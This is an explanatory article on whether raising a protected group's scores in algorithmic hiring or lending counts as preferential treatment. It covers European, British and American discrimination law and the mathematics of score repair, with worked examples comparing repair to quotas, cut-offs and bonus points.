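# Positive action in automated selection: is raising a protected group's scores preferential treatment?

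## What are positive action and preferential treatment?

Positive action is the European and British name for measures that help members of a disadvantaged group overcome disadvantages they already face. Some of these measures don't affect the decision about who gets a job, a university place or a loan. People mostly argue about the ones that do. Suppose an employer has one vacancy and uses a computer model to score applicants' suitability from 0 to 1. A man scores 0.92 and a woman scores 0.90, and few women work in that part of the firm. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, a paper on machine learning and European discrimination law, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) asked whether hiring the woman would count as positive action. They thought judges would find it hard to tell, because a precise-looking score hides how uncertain the estimate is.

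### Selection by score

Employers rely on scores partly because they receive too many applications to read. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025). Software now ranks CVs, rates recorded video interviews and estimates competence from how applicants play small games.

An organisation can use scores to select people in two ways. It can fill a fixed number of places by ranking everyone and taking the top thirty, or the top one. Or it can set a fixed cut-off and take everyone above it, as a lender does when it approves any applicant scoring over 0.85. The difference matters when someone proposes changing the scores. If the number of places is fixed, each person who gains a place displaces someone else. If only the cut-off is fixed, the lender can approve more people without rejecting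 anyone it would have approved before, though it may make more bad loans.

One group often scores lower than another, and either method then selects a smaller share of that group. The disadvantaged group is usually called the "protected group" and the other the "non-protected group". These names are shorthand, because discrimination law protects characteristics that everybody has, such as sex, race and age, so a man whom an employer rejects for being a man has a claim too. Positive action can also benefit men or white people. According to the official notes to Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, for example, the Act allows extra maths classes exclusively for white male pupils at a school where those pupils underperform. *Gender-based positive action in employment in Europe* (McCrudden, 2019), a survey of 31 countries for the European Commission, found that the overwhelming majority frame their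 rules symmetrically, often for "the underrepresented sex". In practice the beneficiaries are mostly women. Hungary's rules could in theory favour men, but the survey's Hungarian expert knew of none that did.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. In Britain, a good motive does not excuse it, as the government told employers in its guidance *Positive action in the workplace* (2023).

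Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American terms, occurs when a rule that is the same for everyone puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify the rule as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Acas, the British workplace advisory service, notes that an employer may do this unintentionally. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer who bases each recruit's salary on their previous one. The rule does not refer to sex, but in an industry where women earn less, it carries the pay gap into the new job.

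Suppose the employer with the scoring model tries to avoid trouble by deleting every applicant's sex from the data. This stops the model from using sex directly, but it does much less to prevent indirect discrimination. The selection can still disadvantage women because CVs and videos contain many proxies for sex. Fabris and colleagues list voice and physical appearance as proxies for gender, and names and spoken languages as proxies for some migration backgrounds. The employer could delete the obvious proxies too, but a learning algorithm is designed to find whatever predicts the outcome. Weerts and colleagues point out that it will probably find subtler proxies, and that each deletion may also make the predictions worse.

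The alternative is to adjust for sex, for example by setting a lower cut-off for women. A man and a woman with the same score can then get different decisions because of their sex, and the man can complain of direct discrimination. However, an employer who ignores group membership may leave indirect discrimination in place.

Employers have some leeway, because unequal results are lawful when the employer can justify the rule that produces them. This helps employers more than applicants. If one group has less schooling on average, that difference may justify a procedure that selects proportionally fewer of its members, even if past discrimination helped cause the difference. Some inequality therefore remains even when employers comply with both prohibitions, and positive action is meant to address it.

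### Formal and substantive equality

Two ideas of equality underlie these concepts. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, regardless of group membership. Substantive equality concerns where people end up, and so also the different positions they start from. The ban on direct discrimination fits the formal idea, and the ban on indirect discrimination partly serves the substantive one. On the formal view, an applicant who scores 0.92 should simply rank above one who scores 0.90, whereas on the substantive view it is fair to ask how the two came by their scores.

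It would be too quick to sort people into supporters of one idea or the other. Alhalwachi (2026), in *Equity or equality?*, writing about universities, observes that no one objects to a ramp for wheelchair users, while many people eventually object when a promotion goes to someone over a better-qualified colleague because of a characteristic. Both are unequal treatment in pursuit of a more equal result. What separates them, more plausibly, is that the ramp takes nothing from any particular colleague and the promotion does. (British law happens to treat disability as a special case. An employer there may favour a disabled person over a non-disabled one without relying on the positive action rules at all.)

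### From outreach to quotas

McCrudden sorts positive action into twelve types and draws them as a pyramid, with the most common and least controversial near the base. Bonus points belong with the measures that can favour a less-qualified candidate, although they have no tier of their own. Here is what six kinds of measure would do for the woman with 0.90, in order of how far each intervenes in the selection.

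| Measure | What the employer does | Effect on the choice between 0.90 and 0.92 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outreach | Advertises the job where more women will see it | None; more women apply |
| Training | Runs preparatory courses for women | None now; she may score higher next time |
| Guaranteed interview | Interviews every woman who meets a minimum standard | She is sure of an interview, and the final choice stays open |
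| Tie-break | Prefers the woman if the two are equally qualified | She gets the job only if 0.90 and 0.92 count as equal |
| Bonus points | Adds a fixed amount, say 0.03, to women's scores | She has 0.93 and gets the job |
| Quota | Reserves the post for a woman | She gets the job if no other woman scores higher |

Preferential treatment is positive action that favours a person in the selection itself because of group membership. McCrudden treats it as beginning with the tie-break, where group membership decides between equally qualified candidates. Outreach and training are not preferential treatment in this sense, because they change who applies and how well prepared applicants are, but everyone is then judged by the same standard.

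Guaranteed interviews are hard to classify as either positive action or preferential treatment. In Norway an invitation to interview counts as a mild form of positive action, and the test of proportionality is less strict for it than for a hiring decision. *Positive action in the workplace* is more restrictive, stating that a quota for interviewing a minimum number of people from an under-represented group could be unlawful, since weaker candidates might go forward to fill it. Much depends on whether interviews are limited. An employer who will interview only ten people is already making a selection, so guaranteeing one applicant a place takes a place from another. Inviting one more applicant displaces no one if the employer interviews everyone above a minimum standard.

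A tie-break only decides between candidates whom the merit ranking leaves level, while bonus points and quotas can lift a lower-ranked candidate over a higher-ranked one. In hiring and promotion, the *Equality Act 2010* permits only the tie-break form of preference. The favoured candidate must be "as qualified as" the other, the employer must not have a policy of favouring the group, and the preference must be proportionate. The European Union's court has set broadly similar limits.

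Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer might treat scores within 0.05 of each other as equal, so that 0.90 and 0.92 would be a tie, and prefer the under-represented group within that band. If the band is wide enough, the tie-break becomes in effect a quota. In an example from the British government, an assessment has a pass mark of 70%, and an employer who treats candidates with 71% and 91% as equals risks a legal challenge. A gap of two points is much smaller, but someone still has to decide how large a gap counts as equal merit, because the scores alone don't determine it.

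The meaning of "positive discrimination" varies between countries. In Britain it commonly means favourable treatment that the law does not allow. Hiring a woman over a better-qualified man to improve the balance of the workforce is unlawful positive discrimination, but choosing her when the two are equally good can be lawful positive action. A quota that disregards merit is also unlawful, while a voluntary target is allowed. Hungarians use "positive discrimination" in everyday speech for positive action in general, and the Swedish term *positiv särbehandling* refers only to preferences.

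Americans use the term "affirmative action". Peggy Mastroianni, then legal counsel of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, treated it as another name for positive action in a 2014 talk. The talk is printed in *Positive Action Measures* (2014), a study by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The British government, however, told employers not to confuse the two and to be wary of American resources. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the measures overlap a great deal but the legal limits on them differ. "Preferential treatment" is the more useful term for most of what follows, since it leaves open whether the treatment is lawful or fair.

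### Measuring the gap

Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply for 30 places, and the employer selects the 30 applicants with the highest scores, 24 men and 6 women. The selection rate is 24% for men and 12% for women. Demographic parity means that these rates are equal. The impact ratio is the protected group's rate divided by the non-protected group's, which here is 12 divided by 24, or 0.5. Under demographic parity, it would be 1.

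The best-known use of the ratio is the American four-fifths rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) compares each group's selection rate with that of the race, sex or ethnic group with the highest rate (in this case men), and federal agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb for spotting selections that deserve a closer look, and a low ratio does not by itself make a selection unlawful.

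The EEOC is moving to withdraw the guidelines that contain it and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC says the withdrawal would not change other agencies' use of the guidelines.

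With 30 places, parity means hiring 20 men and 10 women, so four men lose places they would have had. Meeting the four-fifths rule means hiring 21 men and 9 women, which gives a selection-rate ratio of about 0.86, and three men lose places. If the employer could hire as many people as it liked, no man would lose his place, because it could keep all 24 men and hire 10 women to meet the four-fifths rule or 12 to reach parity.

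None of these figures measures whether the people selected could do the job. This is a weakness if the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, because equal selection rates then require the employer to treat people with similar scores differently, as Weerts and colleagues explain. For the same reason, a ratio of 0.5 cannot by itself show whether the test is fair, since it could come from a fair test and unequal preparation or from a test that marks women down.

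### Preference, or the removal of one?

Score repair changes the scores separately for each group, so that the groups' distributions come closer together while everyone keeps their rank within their own group. In one version, a woman who outscored 80% of the women receives the score of a man who outscored 80% of the men.

After a repair like that, the woman with 0.90 might have 0.94 and get the job, even though nobody has reserved a post or lowered a cut-off. This still appears to be preferential treatment, because the calculation used her sex and she overtook a man who had scored higher.

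But the 0.90 may have been wrong. Perhaps the model learned from past hiring decisions by recruiters who were slow to credit women with ambition or self-confidence. Its scores would then have measurement bias, a systematic gap between what a score records and the quality it should measure, and the man's 0.92 would already include a preference for men. Weerts and colleagues argue that correcting measurement bias is best understood as avoiding discrimination, not as positive action. They concede that the data alone cannot show how much of the difference between men's and women's scores comes from bias and how much from real inequality, so a correction can go too far and become positive action.

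McCrudden asked national experts whether preventing and remedying direct discrimination is a form of positive action. Those from 17 countries answered no and those from ten answered yes. The British expert was among the ten, although the British government has since told employers that getting rid of discriminatory practices does not count as positive action. When an employer raises a protected group's scores, the classification therefore depends on whether the change only removes discrimination from the scores or also gives the group a preference. If it only removes discrimination, then on the majority view the strict conditions on tie-breaks and quotas do not apply, but they might if it does more.

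## How does score repair work?

Score repair ranks each applicant within their own group, then gives them the score at the same rank in a chosen target distribution, which need not be the men's. The employer needs to know each person's raw score and group, but not how the model works. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, saw this as useful for banks, which may get credit scores from an outside firm without seeing its model or the data behind it.

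### The formula

Let F_g(x) be the share of group g that scores x or lower, and let Q(u) be the score that a share u of the target distribution falls at or below. The fully repaired score is

Q(F_g(x)).

F_g turns a person's score into a rank between 0 and 1 within their group, and Q turns that rank back into a score. Neither function decreases, so nobody overtakes a member of their own group. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 within each group, so every group ends up with the target distribution, and the same share of each group clears any cut-off the employer chooses. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, wanted this property because people who deploy a model usually keep adjusting its cut-off, and a method that equalises selection rates at only one cut-off may not equalise them at another.

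Partial repair moves each score a chosen fraction θ (theta) of the way:

(1 − θ)x + θQ(F_g(x)).

At θ = 0 everyone keeps their raw score, and at θ = 1 scores are fully repaired. Zehlike and colleagues link θ = 0 to the belief that the gap between groups is all real, θ = 1 to the belief that it is all bias, and intermediate values to the belief that it is some of each.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) applies the rank-then-score procedure to a model's input data, one attribute at a time. This works only for attributes with a natural order, such as a test mark, and not for something like occupation. It also misses relationships between attributes. If two test marks rise and fall together among men but not among women, a model could still learn something about an applicant's sex from the pair of repaired marks. Repairing the final score avoids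 this problem because there is only one number to repair.

### A worked example

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 places. Both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10, but the men average 60 and the women 52. If the employer uses raw scores, it takes everyone above about 69.8, or about 81 men and 19 women. The impact ratio is 0.23.

Now the employer fully repairs the women's scores, using the men's distribution as the target. A woman who scored 65 did better than about 90% of the women. A man who ranks equally high among the men scored 73, so the employer raises her score to 73. The top 100 now consists of the best tenth of each sex, 50 men and 50 women. To get in, a man needs a raw score of about 72.8 and a woman needs about 64.8. About 31 men with raw scores between 69.8 and 72.8 lose their places to the same number of women with raw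 scores between 64.8 and 69.8.

Every woman in this example gains exactly 8 points, but only because the two curves have the same shape and spread. Feldman and colleagues give an invented example with unequal spreads, using scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and the men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The target is midway between them, with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. The average man gains 75 points. A man with 500, two standard deviations above the men's average, gains 125, while a man with 300, two standard deviations below it, gains 25.

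With partial repair, the 100 places go as follows:

| θ | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Raw score a man needs | Raw score a woman needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81 | 19 | 0.23 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 33 | 0.49 | 71.1 | 67.1 |
| 0.84 | 56 | 44 | 0.80 | 72.2 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 72.8 | 64.8 |

So an employer who wants an impact ratio of 0.8 needs a θ of about 0.84. That gives 55.6 men and 44.4 women before rounding. To reach 0.8 with whole people, the employer must take 55 men and 45 women, which needs a θ of about 0.86. The 0.8 rule of thumb tolerates some inequality, but meeting it still takes this much repair because the employer takes only a tenth of the applicants. At the thin upper end of a bell curve, a small difference in averages makes a large difference in numbers. At θ = 0.84, the women's average is only 1.3 points behind the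 men's, but women still get a fifth fewer places.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that a partial repair of θ reduces the difference between the groups' selection rates, averaged over every possible cut-off, by exactly the fraction θ. The example roughly follows this pattern. Half repair cuts the difference in selection rates from 12.6 percentage points to 6.8, although the impact ratio improves more slowly.

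Partial repair can bring two groups' scores closer together without changing who is selected. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, point out that even a nearly complete repair can leave the groups entirely separate. Suppose one group's scores run evenly from 20 to 30 and the other's from 70 to 80, with a target midway between them. After 80% repair, the scores run from 40 to 50 and from 50 to 60. An employer who takes the top half still takes all of the higher-scoring group and nobody from the other.

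Their alternative is random repair, which gives each person the fully repaired score with probability θ and otherwise keeps the raw one. At θ = 0.8, the groups' selection rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points at any cut-off. However, random repair does not preserve the order within groups. In the example of the 500 men and 500 women, a woman with 60 could keep her score while a woman with 55 moves up to 63, and it would be hard to explain to the first woman why she now ranks lower.

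### When the target matters

The employer in the example used the men's distribution as the target, but it would have filled the 100 places with the same people under any other common target. After full repair, everyone's score is Q(u), where u is their rank within their own group. As long as Q gives different scores to different ranks, a higher u means a higher Q(u), so sorting people by repaired score is the same as sorting them by u. The employer therefore takes everyone whose rank is above 0.9, whichever target it uses.

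Under partial repair this is no longer guaranteed, because part of each raw score remains. In the example, moving the women up to the men's distribution or moving both groups to one midway makes no difference, because the gap shrinks from 8 points to 8(1 − θ) either way. A target with a much wider spread would give a different result. The target also matters if the employer uses the score for anything besides ranking, such as averaging it with an interview mark.

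A fixed cut-off is another matter. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to a lender that approves everyone scoring 70 or more.

| Target for full repair | Men approved | Women approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (raw scores) | 79 | 18 | 97 |
| The men's distribution | 79 | 79 | 159 |
| Midway between the two | 40 | 40 | 81 |
| The women's distribution | 18 | 18 | 36 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. If the lender raises the women's scores, any woman with a raw score of 62 or more gets a loan and no man loses one. If the lender moves both groups' scores to a distribution between the two, a man needs a raw score of 74 and a woman 66, so about 39 men lose their loans and only 22 women gain one. Lowering the men's scores to match the women's distribution equalises the approval rates but helps nobody, which philosophers call levelling down.

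All three repairs produce demographic parity, and they differ only in how many people get loans. The lender could undo most of the effect of the midway target by lowering its cut-off from 70 to 69, which would bring the total back to 97, with about 48 from each group. So in full repair, the target and the cut-off together determine how many people are approved, and applicants' ranks within their groups determine which people. The choice of target matters more if the lender offers better terms to higher scorers, because it then also affects what each borrower pays.

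### Three targets

The oldest of the common targets is the non-protected group's distribution, which comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The paper is built on the principle that people who are similar for the task at hand should be treated similarly. If two groups differ greatly, this principle does not lead to equal selection rates and can even rule them out. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed enforcing the principle within each group and relaxing it between groups. They called this "fair affirmative action" and said openly that it was preferential treatment.

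Their version, which is more complicated than the rank formula, gives each member of the protected group a lottery over members of the non-protected group. Each protected member then receives the same treatment as the person drawn. The method chooses the lotteries so that people move as short a distance as possible and similar members of the protected group face similar odds. With a single score, the rank formula has much the same effect without a lottery.

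Dwork and colleagues also argued that comparisons between groups may rest on less reliable information than comparisons within a group, which would be a reason to treat the two differently. Every form of score repair depends on a similar assumption, because it discards the raw comparison between a man and a woman but keeps the comparison between two women. If the test is bad at telling strong female candidates from weak ones, repair will preserve its mistakes.

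Feldman and colleagues used a median distribution as the target. Its score at each rank is the median of the groups' scores at that rank. This target minimises the total distance to the groups' distributions, where the distance between two distributions is how far scores have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. With two groups, any score between theirs gives the same total, so taking the midpoint is a convention. The median is more distinctive with more groups. If three groups have scores of 40, 50 and 90 at some rank, the median is 50 however far ahead the third group is.

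The middle distribution, which mathematicians call the Wasserstein barycentre, uses an average instead. For two groups that make up shares w₁ and w₂ of the applicants, its score at rank u is

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u),

where Q₁ and Q₂ give each group's own score at that rank. It minimises the total squared distance, weighted by group size. Zehlike and colleagues and del Barrio and colleagues both recommend it, and one attraction for Zehlike and colleagues is that it does not hold up a privileged group's distribution as the standard for everybody else.

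That attraction is weaker when the protected group is small. With 500 men and 500 women, the middle distribution averages 56 and everyone's score moves 4 points. If women made up only a tenth of the applicants, it would average 59.2, so using it would be close to using the men's distribution. Men's scores would fall by 0.8 points and women's would rise by 7.2.

### The optimality theorem

Zehlike and colleagues proved that, among all the ways of giving every group the same distribution (full repair), moving each group by rank onto the middle distribution changes people's scores the least, measured by the average squared change. This method also changes the gaps between members of the same group the least, again measured in squares, and keeps everyone in order within their group. The proof assumes that scores have finite variance and are continuous, so that in effect no two people have the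 same score.

The middle distribution is the better target only because the changes in score are squared. In the example, it moves all 1,000 people by 4 points, for an average squared change of 16. Raising only the women moves 500 people by 8 points, for an average squared change of 32. If you measure the change in plain points, the average is 4 in both cases and neither target is better. The theorem's other criterion doesn't separate them either, since everyone of the same sex moves by the same amount and the gaps within each sex stay the same. Zehlike and colleagues defend squaring on the ground that a score loses its usefulness faster and faster as it moves away from the truth.

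That defence holds only if the raw scores are close to the truth. Zehlike and colleagues define the decision-maker's utility as closeness to the raw scores, so the theorem cannot show that repaired scores predict performance better or that the employer gets better staff. If the test understates women's ability by 8 points and measures men correctly, raising women's scores by 8 points would correct the error, while the "optimal" repair leaves everyone's score 4 points too low. Zehlike and colleagues accept that raw scores may contain some bias, but say that a model whose scores are too far from reality should be discarded rather than repaired.

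The theorem also doesn't cover partial repair. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that no other adjustment can both change the scores by fewer points on average than partial repair does and leave a smaller average difference in selection rates.

del Barrio and colleagues reached the middle distribution by asking about accuracy. Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay. It could use the raw scores together with group membership, or it could use the fully repaired scores alone. They proved a limit on how many more mistakes it makes in the second case, on the assumption that the chance of repayment changes gradually with the score. The limit grows with the distance that the scores have moved, and the middle distribution makes it as small as possible.

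The limit can be very loose. If one extra point changes the chance of repayment by at most two percentage points, the limit in the example is 23 additional mistakes per 100 decisions with the middle distribution and 32 with the men's. The real numbers could be far smaller, and the middle distribution could even cause more additional mistakes than the men's. Del Barrio and colleagues say that the limit offers only guidelines.

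Full repair can still leave people worse off than members of the other group who had similar raw scores. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. One group's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 1, and a college admits the top half of all applicants. On raw scores, it admits everyone in the second group. After full repair onto the middle distribution, it admits half of each group. The best member of the first group and the worst member of the second both start with about 0.5, but end up with 0.75 and 0.25 respectively.

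### New applicants and small samples

The example assumed that the employer knows both distributions exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from past applicants, and new applicants have scores that nobody in the sample had. This is a minor problem for a single score, because the employer can interpolate between neighbouring scores. It is harder when the repair covers several features at once. Earlier methods calculated repaired values only for the people in the data, so the employer had to solve the whole problem again for each new batch of applicants.

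*A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) deals with this by fitting a smooth function through the existing repairs and applying it to new applicants. The function preserves a version of order that makes sense for several features together. It is valid only while new applicants resemble the old ones. If the employer advertises somewhere else and attracts different women, a woman's rank among last year's applicants no longer matches her rank among this year's.

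Employers often do not know which group each applicant belongs to. An employer with thousands of applications might have gender and religion recorded only for the few people who filled in a voluntary survey. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, learn the repair from a small sample of this kind and apply it to everyone else. They too assume a stable population. They also need a group for every person whose score they repair, so someone has to estimate the group where it is not recorded, and a man misclassified as a woman gets the repair meant for women.

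Unlike the basic formula, their method also repairs scores separately at each level of some unprotected characteristic, such as college education. The scores of graduates in one group move towards those of graduates in the other, but any difference in how many people graduated stays in the data. This repair is smaller and will not generally produce equal selection rates overall.

A sample that mirrors the population may include too few people from a minority to repair that group's scores well. In a second paper, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport* (2024), Langbridge and colleagues propose collecting data on each group until adding one more person changes the estimate of that group's distribution by less than a chosen threshold. The number of people needed then depends on the group's own scores rather than its share of the population.

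### Small groups, ties and overlapping groups

Small groups are a problem because a rank among ten people is much less reliable than a rank among 500. Suppose only ten women apply and the employer ranks them only against each other. The best of them gets the same score as a top man. But about one time in twenty, more than a quarter of all women would beat the best of ten chosen at random. In that case, she gets a top score only because no stronger women happened to apply.

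The method can fail when there is only one vacancy. The best man and the best woman both hold the highest rank in their group, so full repair may leave them tied. A common convention computes rank by dividing a person's position by the group's size plus one. Under that convention, the best of 100 men has a rank of 0.990 and the best of 50 women has 0.980, so the man gets the job whatever either of them scored. An employer with few applicants would do better to take the distributions from a large pool of past applicants.

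Feldman and colleagues handled groups of unequal size by dividing each group into as many bands as the smallest group has members. If there are 20 women and 1,000 men, each band holds 50 men, and full repair gives all 50 the same score, even if their original scores differed. Zehlike and colleagues tested their method on 100,000 simulated people. With θ set to 0, which should change nothing, about a quarter of the top 2,000 dropped out of the top 2,000. They advise against using the method where only the first 10 to 100 people in a ranking will be accepted, which rules out much ordinary hiring.

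Tied scores cause a related problem. If 30% of the women have exactly 50, the formula must give them all the same repaired score, so the women's distribution cannot match a smooth target. Zehlike and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to separate them. del Barrio and colleagues split each person into several weighted copies with different repaired scores, which makes the distributions match exactly. This works for data used to train a model, but a real applicant can get only one result, which would have to be drawn at random from her copies.

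People also belong to several groups at once. An employer who repairs scores by sex alone may leave black women well behind white women. The usual solution is to treat each combination as its own group, and Zehlike and colleagues allow a different θ for each, so that a group facing more bias can get more repair. But each added two-way characteristic doubles the number of groups and leaves the employer with less information about each one. Five characteristics make 32 groups, so 1,000 applicants would average about 31 per group, with far fewer in the rare combinations.

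### When the protected group scores higher

The formula does not ensure that a repair helps the protected group. If the women in some year averaged 60 and the men 52, full repair onto the men's distribution would lower every woman's score by 8 points, and repair onto the middle distribution would lower it by 4. Zehlike and colleagues list this among their method's main limitations and recommend looking at how the groups performed before setting θ. They also suggest that if one part of a disadvantaged group scores high and another scores low, the employer could treat the parts as separate groups and leave the high-scoring part's scores mostly unchanged.

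The spread of scores matters as well as the average. Suppose the women average 52 and the men 60 as before, but the women's standard deviation is 15 and the men's is 10. Most women score lower than men at the same rank within their own group, but about the top 5% score higher. Full repair onto the men's distribution therefore raises most women's scores but lowers the highest ones, so a woman with 82 drops to 80. The employer could avoid lowering scores by repairing them only upwards, but the two distributions would then no longer match, and a larger share of women than of men would pass any cut-off above 76.

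## How does score repair differ from other interventions?

Score repair changes a model's scores without changing the model. An employer who wants to hire more women could instead act earlier, on who applies or how the model learns, or later, on the cut-offs or the ranked list. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), classifies these methods by when they act. It separates changes to the scores, the formula and the ranked result for hand-written scoring formulas, and changes before, during and after training for models that learn from examples. Repairing a model's scores comes after training, while Feldman and colleagues' repair of the input data comes before it.

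The table lists the interventions from earliest to latest. Legally, it matters whether an employer considers an applicant's own sex when judging her, and the employer will want to know whether the method fixes the result in advance.

| Where it acts | Example | Does the employer use the applicant's group to judge her? | Does it fix the result in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant pool | Outreach | No | No |
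| Training data | Balanced sampling | Not necessarily | No |
| Model or formula | A penalty during training; new weights | Not necessarily | No |
| Scores | Bonus points, score repair | Yes | Full repair gives equal selection rates; partial repair and a flat bonus fix no share |
| Cut-offs | One cut-off for men, another for women | Yes | Yes, if the employer sets them from the current applicants' scores |
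| Ranked list | A minimum share of women | Yes | Yes, if enough women apply |
| Final tie | Preferring women within a band of near-equal scores | Only within the band | No |

### Changing the pool, the data or the model

Outreach can increase the number of women hired without narrowing the gap in selection rates. In the earlier example, 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 places, and the men average 8 points more. On raw scores, the employer hires 81 men and 19 women. If outreach brings in another 500 women with the same spread of scores, the employer hires about 70 men and 30 women. But twice as many women have now applied, and the impact ratio falls from 0.23 to 0.21.

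Balanced sampling changes the examples a model learns from. Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 past applicants, and it hired 240 of the 800 men and 30 of the 200 women. A model trained on these records can learn that men are hired at twice the rate of women. The firm draws a new training set with 250 hired men, 250 hired women, 250 rejected men and 250 rejected women, repeating records where it has too few. In the new set, half of each sex got the job, so information that indicates only a person's sex no longer helps the model predict who was hired.

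The firm needs to know the sex of its past applicants to do this, but not that of new ones. The method has two weaknesses. The 250 hired women are 30 women, each copied about eight times, so a few careers heavily influence what the model learns. Women will also still score lower if the model learns to reward years of experience and the women who apply have fewer.

A firm can also change what the model is trained to do. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich describe DELTR, which trains a ranking model to make accurate predictions but adds a penalty whenever the protected group has a lower average chance of coming top than the non-protected group. A gap in the other direction carries no penalty. The firm chooses how heavily the penalty counts. Because the penalty applies only during training, it does not guarantee any particular result for the next batch of applicants.

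If the score comes from a simple formula, the employer can change the weights. The survey describes an admissions officer who weights school grades and a verbal test equally, and finds 150 women in the top 500 when she wanted at least 200. A program can search for the nearest weights that meet her target, perhaps 0.45 and 0.55. The same formula then scores everyone, without using their sex, although the officer chose it for its effect on women. The search may find nothing, though. If women average less than men on every component, no positive weights will make the two averages equal.

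In *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2020) compared changing the weights with adding bonus points, using data from a sought-after engineering degree in Chile. Bonus points made the admission rates of richer and poorer applicants almost equal, with little loss in predicted first-year grades. Changing the weights gave a worse trade-off between equal admission rates and predicted grades. The choice of method mattered less for men and women, whose scores differed less to begin with.

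### Cut-offs, quotas and full repair

To set separate cut-offs, the employer ranks men and women separately, decides how many to take from each group, and sets each group's cut-off at the score of the last person selected. In the example, equal selection rates mean taking 50 from each group, which puts the men's cut-off at 72.8 and the women's at 64.8. Full repair selects the same 50 men and 50 women, and so does a proportional quota, which reserves half the places for women because half the applicants are women.

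Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, proved that if two methods keep everyone in order within their own group and select the same number from the protected group, they select the same people. If an employer with 100 places takes 50 women in order, it must take the 50 highest-scoring women and the 50 highest-scoring men. Such methods can differ only in how many women they take. Full repair is therefore no better than a proportional quota at choosing which women to hire. Anyone who supports or opposes a proportional quota because of who gets the jobs should take the same view of full repair.

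Rescoring people by their group's distribution is a similar intervention. The employer can replace each score with the person's percentile in their own group, as American job testers once did in a practice called within-group norming. Or it can subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. A woman who scores 65 is then 1.3 standard deviations above the average woman, level with a man who scores 73. Percentiles always select the same people as full repair. Standardised scores are certain to do so only when the two groups' distributions have the same shape, because standardising matches only their averages and spreads.

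Mathioudakis and colleagues found the equivalence in the Chilean data. They repaired each exam result and school grade separately, combined them into an admission score, and selected exactly the same applicants as with the bonus that equalised admission rates. The match was partly luck, because repairing components separately can change the order of applicants within a group once the components are added together.

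The equivalence no longer holds when quotas cover several characteristics at once. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich give an example with four places, of which at least two must go to women, two to men, and one to each of three racial groups. The selection with the highest total score consists of two white men with 19 and 18, a black woman with 10 and an Asian woman with 6. It leaves out a white woman with 16 and a black man with 11, so it does not follow score order among women or among black applicants. Choosing the white man with 19, the white woman, the black man and the Asian woman would also satisfy the quotas, with a total one point lower.

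Timing can also matter, because an employer who interviews people one at a time and decides on the spot cannot compare everyone first. A standard strategy is to see a few applicants without hiring any, then take the first who beats them all. Suppose the employer wants one man and one woman, and six people arrive in this order: a man with a score of 7, a woman with 4, a man with 8, a woman with 5, a man with 9 and a woman with 3. If the employer uses the first two arrivals as a common benchmark, it hires the man with 8, rejects the woman with 5 for falling short of 7, and has to take the woman with 3 because she is the last woman left. With a separate benchmark for women, set by the woman with 4, it hires the woman with 5.

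### Flat bonuses and partial repair

An employer that knows all the scores and the number of places can choose a flat bonus for women that matches any quota, as Mathioudakis and colleagues showed. The bonus that equalises selection rates is the difference between the two cut-offs, which is 8 points in the example.

The bonus stays at 8 points for any number of places only because the two curves have the same shape and spread. In the earlier case, where the women's standard deviation is 15 and the men's is 10, the bonus would change with the number of places.

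| Places | Men's cut-off for equal rates | Women's cut-off for equal rates | Bonus needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 72.8 | 71.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 80.5 | 82.8 | −2.3 |

If an employer with 100 places added the 8-point difference in averages to women's scores, it would hire about 72 women and 28 men. With 20 places, it would have to take points away from women to select women and men at equal rates. Full repair makes these adjustments automatically.

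When the applicants change from year to year, a bonus can still overcome only the same gap in scores, so the number of women selected may change, whereas a quota keeps that number fixed however large the gap becomes. Kitahara and Okumura (2026), in *School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments*, cite the points that China adds to minority students' university entrance exam results, and call bonuses a more moderate form of preference because they need not reverse every comparison. For example, a student who is 20 points ahead stays ahead of someone who gets a bonus of 10. Full repair is like a quota in that the gap it overcomes can vary. If the women's scores fell by another 5 points next year, full repair would add another 5 points to each of them.

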